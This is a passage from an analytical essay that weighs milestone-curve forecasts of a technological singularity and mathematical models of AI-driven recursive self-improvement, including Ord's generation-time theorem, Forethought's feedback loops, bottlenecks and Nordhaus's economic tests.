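The two curves fit the past about equally well but give very different dates for the next milestones:

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential | S-curve, 2012 | S-curve, revised 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

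In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) declared the exponential trend refuted because he had seen none of the milestones it predicted for 2008 (2009 in his other papers), 2015 and 2018. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) counted five missing milestones and kept 2033 as the date of the next milestone, which would perhaps be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology.

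Modis then changed his mind about AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts its emergence in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. That was ten years earlier than he had forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential forecast, so this single observation fits neither curve well. He refitted the S-curve to human history alone, with AI at about the peak, and now expects the next milestone around 2050. He repeated the forecast in May 2026 in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, though he called the method a heuristic. The last four gaps between milestones in his new table are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps are shrinking less steeply than before but haven't begun to lengthen, so the decline he describes is still only a prediction.

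Modis has made badly wrong forecasts with S-curves before. In 2012 he wrote that the Internet rush was over for the time being, and that the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% within ten years. By 2022, about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

### Who decides what counts?

Modis says no milestone appeared between 1995 and 2023. Korotayev's formula, continued from the Internet in 1995, predicts one each time the years left before 2029 halve, which would be in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and at the end of 2026. Someone who favoured the hyperbola could fill all four dates with advances in AI: the neural network breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, GPT-3 in 2020, the first "reasoning" models in 2024, and AI systems' solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. Someone who preferred the S-curve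 could instead count these as one milestone, "AI", as Modis does with radio, the car and the aeroplane.

The forecast's accuracy depends on that decision, and the method gives no rule for making it. The 2025 forecast puts the next milestone about 27 years after AI. If the mathematics of 2026 counts as a separate milestone, the gap is three years, the change due to AI becomes nine times what Modis forecast, and his curve no longer fits. If it counts as part of the 2023 milestone, the forecast is safe until about 2050.

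Modis tried to make the choice of milestones less personal. For the 2025 list he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates and counted an event as major only if it appeared at least twice in his data. But only two laureates are named as suggesting additions, and 25 of the 128 candidate events came from ChatGPT, whose suggestions Modis checked and edited. Outside opinions also can't settle how many separate events make one milestone, which affects the dates.

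### The same curve without any history

A list can produce Korotayev's curve even if history never accelerated. Suppose that someone chooses events evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the present, so that each is k times closer to today than the one before. With k = 2, they might lie 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. An event x years ago is followed by one x/k years ago, so

gap = x − x/k = x × (k − 1)/k

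rate = 1/gap = [k/(k − 1)] / x

Since x is the present year minus t, this is exactly C / (T − t), where C is k/(k − 1) and T is the year the person drew up the list. With k = 2, C is 2, which is very close to Korotayev's 2.05 even though the calculation uses no information about the events.

People have good reason to choose events in roughly this way, because they know the recent past in more detail. A decade of the 20th century can supply as many candidates as a million years of the Stone Age. Modis raised the problem himself in 2012, after somebody told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years, and acknowledged that fading memory alone could explain the pattern. His bins bias the result in the same direction, because a bin that covers a billion years and one that covers a few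 decades can each yield one milestone.

Real lists are less regular than the example, but this barely lowers R². In Modis's list, the gap after a milestone ranges from 34% to 90% of the time then remaining until 2000. Even errors this large have little effect on R² because the dates cover eight powers of ten. Setting T to 2000, the year Modis counted back from, lowers the R² of the fit only from 0.9989 to 0.9986. The fit puts the singularity in 2029 rather than 2000 mainly because of the long last gap, from 1950 to 1995.

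The writer Kevin Kelly made a version of this objection in about 2006 and reposted it twenty years later, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The milestone charts measure time backwards from the present, so the line always runs towards "now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, Kelly argued, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. His objection holds for these charts. Removing everything after the Industrial Revolution from Modis's dates and setting T to 1800 still gives a fit with an R² of 0.998. But Kelly goes too far when he concludes that every such singularity is an illusion of perspective, because the population curve uses calendar dates and measured quantities, and its T doesn't depend on when the curve is drawn.

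Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, later applied the same method to the stages of the universe after the Big Bang and found a mirror image of the earlier curve, with the rate falling in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. The R² was 0.999996, which Korotayev concedes is too good. Each stage lasted vastly longer than everything before it, so the gap between two events is almost equal to the time since the Big Bang, and the curve follows from the definition of the rate, "independent of the data". Korotayev instead proposes numbering the events and checking whether the time changes by the same factor at each step. The cosmic stages then score 0.97. This test removes the circular definition, but selection remains a problem because a person who picks events evenly on a logarithmic scale will also pass it.

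### Does it help that the lists agree?

Korotayev had serious doubts about the milestone lists when he first saw them, and he still disputes many of the events and dates. He was persuaded because Modis and Panov had arrived at nearly identical curves without knowing of each other's work. They had no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while Panov relied mostly on Russian ones. Their lists have little in common between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans, and the origin of life is the only event to which both give the same date.

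This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that one man's taste produced the curve, but the two men could still have shared a habit that produced it. If the curve came from the events themselves, two good lists ought to contain mostly the same events. These two have similar spacing but differ in their events, as one would expect if both men looked back from about the year 2000 and chose fewer events the further back they looked. Another list that Korotayev discusses has almost twice as many entries as Panov's for the period since the invention of agriculture, and it gives the same kind of curve.

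Korotayev also connects the lists to population. Population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and the rate of milestones has a correlation of 0.997 with population. This would fit the theory that more people have more ideas. But any two quantities that grow in proportion to 1/(T − t), with nearly the same T, will be almost perfectly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. If the milestones did depend on population, they should also have stopped accelerating when population did.

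Modis responds to the problem of memory by arguing that the greatest events are remembered however old they are, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anything so important to have been forgotten. He is probably right about forgetting, but this leaves the forecast dependent on six dates, and most of the uncertainty is in how he grouped the events behind them.

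## When does self-improvement lead to runaway growth?

Since the historical records can't date an explosion driven by AI, another approach is to model Good's loop and work out when each round comes faster than the last. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if the loop depends on something AI can't supply.

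### One equation with three outcomes

The simplest model is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the time scale. The exponent r determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and growth is hyperbolic.

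In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. Here are some results when the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 2 years | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 (quadratic) | 1.4 years | 75 years | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.5 (hyperbolic) | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
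| 2 (hyperbolic) | 6 months | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Above r = 1 the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a general limit. If A always grows at least as fast as k × A^r, with r above 1, it reaches infinity no later than

T = A₀^(1 − r) / [k × (r − 1)]

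where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ and k both equal to 1, T is 1 for r = 2, 10 for r = 1.1 and 100 for r = 1.01. As r falls towards 1 the date recedes, but it disappears only when r reaches 1.

### When AI does the research

Many recent models get their value of r from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, or "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once get only twice as much done. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times better, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage improvement per year.

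With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1, so progress slows down. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how AI changes the result (Ord, 2026, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is in effect L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

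dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this reduces to the simple model with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, so r is 0.75. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. They produce only 1.41 times as much research because some of their work is duplicated, and the next improvement of the same percentage takes 1.68 times as much research. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 19% longer than the last. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes more than two years.

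Exchanging the two values makes λ 0.75, β 0.5 and r 1.25. Twice as many AI researchers produce 1.68 times as much, and the next improvement is only 1.41 times harder, so each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. If the first again takes six months, the tenth takes about five and a half weeks, and the formula reaches infinity after 38 months.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes the threshold in terms of research papers. In its example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many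 fit into eight months. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The essay also uses r, but for the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. This is λ/β in Jones's terms, and it passes 1 at the same point as 1 + λ − β.

### Weak links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, the existing level of technology directly affects the next improvement, with a strength of 1 − β. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The second loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links.

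In the example with r = 1.25, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the AI workforce, which raises research output by 0.75%. If a 1% gain raised the systems' usefulness in research by only 0.6%, the second loop would have a strength of 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Adding 0.5 for the first loop gives r = 0.95, so progress would slow instead of accelerating. The links can also weaken over time, so a loop that accelerates today may later stop accelerating.

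Jones's equation counts researchers without regard to what each can do. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the AI systems become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks this makes the equation implausible for AI research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. With computing power and human staff fixed, an explosion then requires two conditions:

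λ × η > β

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Here η is the percentage by which a 1% advance in technology raises AI research output per unit of computing power. When η is 1, the first condition is the threshold from Jones's equation. The second condition concerns which tasks AI can do. The same 1% advance shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another.

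If λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.6, then μ must exceed 0.27, which means that each doubling of technology has to remove at least 17% of the remaining human share. Efficiency gains can't compensate for slower automation, because the remaining human tasks would hold research back. Automation can't compensate for poor efficiency either, because the same computing power would have to cover more tasks. In this model, runaway growth is possible even if some research always needs human work, provided that the human share shrinks fast enough.

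### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Computer scientists were deriving dates from such loops long before economists took up the subject. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, considered what would happen if AI systems did the research that makes computers faster. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

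2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

The formula gives infinite speed after four years. This corresponds to r = 2 in the simple model, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0, which means that researchers never duplicate one another's work and ideas never get harder to find. Both assumptions are generous, since chipmakers have needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace of improvement.

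The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has two equations and includes money:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

In Solomonoff's equations, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Theary computing power a dollar buys is x, and R is annual spending on AI. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1. If R is 1, the first year's spending would buy, at starting prices, as much AI as the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, so a 99% cut delays the date by about 17 years.

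Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, and compared this to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much of this optimism a singularity requires. In his model, computers add to the world's knowledge, W, at a rate proportional to their total power, V. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, but judged this "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If V grows only in proportion to W, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If V grows as W², the model again produces a singularity. V could grow this way if the power of each computer and the number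 of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge.

Ord restates Moravec's condition in terms of generations of machines. Speed doesn't have to double each time. Suppose that the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first and designs its successor in proportionally less time. If the first generation takes two years, the total is

2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) = 3.3 years

If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, but so slowly that the first million generations would take just 29 years.

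### Superexponential growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, all growth faster than exponential leads to a finite-time singularity, but other equations allow such growth without one. Moravec tried a rate of improvement slightly above proportional, A × (1 + log A), and got a double exponential, which is finite at every date (Moravec, 2003, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*). When he squared the term in brackets, he got a finite-time singularity again.

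Ord explains the difference with a general test. Write the rate of improvement as f(A), which can be any function that stays above zero. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. If the total is infinite, A never does. Mathematicians call this Osgood's criterion.

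If A grows at the rate f(A) = A², it climbs from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential, and the time to climb from 1 to A is log A, which has no upper limit. If f(A) = A log A, the time depends on log(log A), which also has no upper limit but rises extremely slowly. Going from 10 to 10^100 takes 228 units of time when f(A) = A, but only 4.6 when f(A) = A log A. Growth at the rate A log A is therefore superexponential but has no finite-time singularity.

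Ord gives an example of how double exponential growth could arise. If each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size A, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil defended his double exponential with a similar argument. But only a narrow range of functions behaves like this, and even slight duplication of work or depletion of the easier discoveries could push growth below that range.

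A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is approaching. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a singularity will occur, because t* depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. A value of r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but progress could still slow at higher levels, and a value below 1 doesn't rule an explosion out.

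### Why the generation time matters

These equations assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, somebody has to train the new model or build the new chip first. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, each step can take months or years. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time.

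If Aₙ is the level after n rounds, the model becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time in the continuous version. In steps, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It stays finite after every round because each round adds a finite amount, and this is true for any choice of f(A). A can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then.

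This is possible if the rounds get shorter fast enough, as in Solomonoff's sum. Ord's theorem states that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- A eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If A has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds won't take it beyond that limit. When both conditions hold, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level before then.

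A singularity requires both conditions, but a process that fails one of them can still be more explosive, by any practical standard, than a process that meets both. Ord gives an example of each. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum, so A reaches infinity after about 100.6 units. One unit before that date, after 10^200 rounds, A has risen by only 461.

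A minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If each round of self-improvement takes at least a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, however large the gain from each. This limit holds even if doubling times shrink. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, each round contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round takes the same time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. Redesigning a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps, may take only seconds. But a system that keeps rewriting only its scaffold, and not the model inside, would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord's argument against a singularity depends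 on this practical judgment, which seems sound, as well as on the theorem.

### How much does retraining slow things down?

A long generation time may matter even if it could eventually shrink. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the effect of having to train each new model from scratch, which took about three months at the time. Its middle assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.2 in the simple model. Retraining raises this to six doublings, because developers have to use one to halve training time instead of making the model more capable. Progress still accelerates, with r at about 1.17.

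Retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In one simulation, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. The note calls these results rough and concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training initially takes about three months. Shorter training runs, or large improvements that don't need retraining, would weaken that conclusion.

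Both simulations reach infinity because they set no minimum time for each improvement. With a minimum of one day or one week, they would not reach infinity, although most of the earlier acceleration could remain.

### Ord's four phases

If generation time has a minimum, growth becomes exponential instead of reaching a singularity. Suppose that in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as before, and computers are then 16 times as fast. Every later doubling also takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold per year from then on. After four years, when the original formula gives infinity, computers are 32 times as fast, and a year later they are 512 times as fast.

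Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow this pattern and divides it into four phases, numbered from zero:

- **Phase 0:** Humans do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so growth is superexponential.
- **Phase 2:** The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
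- **Phase 3:** AI approaches some upper limit, and the curve flattens into the top of an S.

Physics could set the limit in phase 3, but the kind of chip, the training data or the design of the first AI system in the series could impose one much earlier. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels of ability.

The phases depend on the assumption that each round improves AI by the same percentage. If the percentage falls because ideas get harder to find, growth in phase 2 will be slower than exponential. If it rises, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth stays superexponential even after the generation time has stopped shrinking. Ord acknowledges that other patterns are possible. He is on firmer ground in arguing that the pattern of growth in phase 1 has to change when the generation time stops falling.

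Progress could be rapid even without runaway growth. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, but the shape of the curve would not change. Ord thinks that alone would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. A loop below the threshold can also produce a burst of rapid progress. In one case from the earlier Forethought essay, software first doubles in a month because millions of AI researchers have just become available, and each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before. Although progress slows, software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

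### Three loops with different delays

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers loops in which AI designs better chips and in which robots build more of them. These are its estimates, which it describes as very rough:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible growth in effective computing power |
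|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

Effective computing power means physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work in the loop and that nothing like regulation or war interferes. The figure for chip production covers energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another nine powers of ten.

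The software loop has the shortest delay, and AI will probably automate it first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can observe it in their own offices. It is also the loop most likely to die out. Chip production is the most likely to keep accelerating, though each round takes years. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too scarce.

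If the software loop proves too weak, the other loops could still push growth past the threshold. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together, and at 90% for all three loops. In its most gradual scenario, long delays at first keep AI from advancing faster than it did between 2020 and 2024, but years later AI's abilities double every few months or faster.

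The table also shows why delays could matter before physical limits do. A trillionfold improvement in software is about 40 doublings. In the earlier example with r = 1.25, whose first doubling takes six months, about 25 of those 40 fall within the last three months, the length of a single training run. Unless training had become much shorter by then, developers would have to find all 25 improvements without the help of any model trained on the earlier ones. Software progress would almost certainly fall behind the curve well before it reached physical limits.

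The loops also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Ord's theorem rules out a literal singularity if every loop has a minimum generation time. The simulation is better evidence that several weak loops can together overcome diminishing returns than it is for the six-year date, which depends on how quickly laboratories and factories can turn each advance into the next.

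## What could slow or stop the acceleration?

A self-improving loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how quickly problems get harder in several industries by comparing the number of researchers with the progress they made. In every case they studied, effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

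The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points to falling research productivity in medicine and farming. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and Thorstad argues that this pattern comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too.

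Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the chip study, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. It is hardly surprising that this takes more people. But an explosion consists of doublings, and doublings did come to require more people.

Doubling chip density became harder over time, but not by enough to stop a self-improving loop from accelerating. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years while density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. A loop would stop accelerating only if that increase reached 100%. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, chip design would have been well within the explosive range. It was not, because human research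 staffs cannot double every two years.

AI software is a harder case than chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, is the fullest recent reply to the objections. It relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. When total research doubled, software doubled between 1.2 and 1.9 times, so each software doubling took about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much research as the last. If AI did all the research, those returns held and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

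Chan and colleagues acknowledge limited data and substantial uncertainty, and the lower estimate is close to the threshold. Thorstad warns that even mild diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many rounds. But the AI workforce compounds too, so his warning applies only if ideas start getting harder to find faster than they have so far. That will presumably happen as AI approaches some upper limit. Steep diminishing returns could prevent any explosion, but on present estimates they are more likely to determine how long one lasts.

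### Felten's chess example

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought that the loop might hardly accelerate at all. In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, he showed the strength of chess programs since the 1980s in Elo points. On this rating scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of improvement might depend only on the logarithm of its intelligence:

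dA/dt = k × log A

With such diminishing returns, intelligence would grow roughly as T × log T, where T is elapsed time, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten found this very plausible and thought the burden of proof was on those who expect an explosion.

Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, a 200-point lead 3.2 to 1 and a 400-point lead 10 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress could equally well be called linear, if measured in points, or exponential, if measured in odds.

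This removes the apparent evidence for diminishing returns, but it is not evidence for an explosion. Ord shows that replacing a measure with its logarithm never creates or removes a finite-time singularity, because if either grows without limit by a certain date, so does the other. Whether an explosion happens depends on how a machine's ability affects the speed of its own improvement. The chess record is not evidence about this, because better chess programs do not write their successors. Felten's equation would rule out an explosion if it described AI research, but Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which come from AI research, suggest the opposite.

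### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Work that AI researchers can't do may hold up everything else, however fast they multiply. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth depends more on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve than on those that machines do best. Thorstad applies their point to algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can become faster without limit and the rest can't become faster at all, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

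Suppose that a research project consists of two equally long tasks, writing code and running experiments. If x is the speed of the coding and y the speed of the experiments, the speed of the whole project is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

If a project spends half its time on coding and half on experiments, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55% of the original time and the rate of output rises to about 1.8 times the original. Even if the coding takes no time at all, the experiments still take half the original time, so the rate of output can at most double.

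The harmonic mean suits tasks that can't easily replace one another. If good code could partly make up for too few experiments, a geometric mean might fit better. If one could replace the other completely, output would be an ordinary average:

| Speed of coding | Poor substitutes (harmonic) | Partial substitutes (geometric) | Perfect substitutes (ordinary average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
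| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 5,000.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. In the harmonic example, however, research continues indefinitely at twice its old speed. The limit also depends on how much of the work cannot be sped up. If that part takes up a tenth of the original time, output can rise tenfold, and if it takes up a hundredth, output can rise a hundredfold. In Tadepalli's model, growth can even run away if the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this reply in principle, but they note that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate.

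*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical essay, reports that every experiment designed to test the hypothesis has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. This is the result to expect from the harmonic mean when AI improves one part of the process and people control the rest, and the essay quotes a review of deep learning which found that people had controlled the important choices at every stage. The experiments are good evidence that partial loops stall, but nobody has yet run a complete loop.

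### Nordhaus's tests

Cheaper computing may also fail to transform the whole economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, according to *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015). If information can easily replace labour, materials and other inputs, or if consumers shift their spending towards it, this progress could make growth extremely fast. If neither happens, further progress in computing will eventually become irrelevant to the economy.

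Nordhaus defined the economic singularity as growth above 20% a year and looked for signs of it in American data. Two of his seven tests were positive:

| Expected sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
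| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | The fall relative to wages slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio had drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Software went from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
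| Wages grow faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

Even the signs that pointed toward a singularity were changing slowly. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate of change, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a comparable share. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and recommended repeating the tests as new data came in.

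The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now does this monthly with twelve indicators, only three of which come from a later list of six by Nordhaus. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it expects the ratio to fall, not rise, once machines drive growth. On 1 July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence, and six as neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Overall, it saw "no decisive evidence".

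The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have continued to rise as they did before. They count as strong because the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so an old trend qualifies if it persists. Nordhaus judged that much the same trends were a century away from the levels that would indicate a singularity.

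One year of high productivity growth can also be a misleading sign of acceleration. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, almost double the average of the past decade. But by July the lab's tracker showed no break from the trend in labour productivity growth.

The economic data therefore don't support claims that an economic singularity has begun. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen next, because AI software could improve enormously inside a few companies before other businesses put it to use. Felten similarly observed that computing power had improved some ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence, because people still had to find ways to turn it into better health or other things they value.

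Later growth models also make Nordhaus's condition look less strict. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that data and capital together can produce a finite-time singularity even if labour and capital are not easy substitutes at first. Output produces data, data make machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. Growth stays finite with data or capital alone. The result requires machines to be able to replace people completely within each task eventually, so it does not apply if there is an essential task they can never fully take over.

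### Ceilings and speed limits

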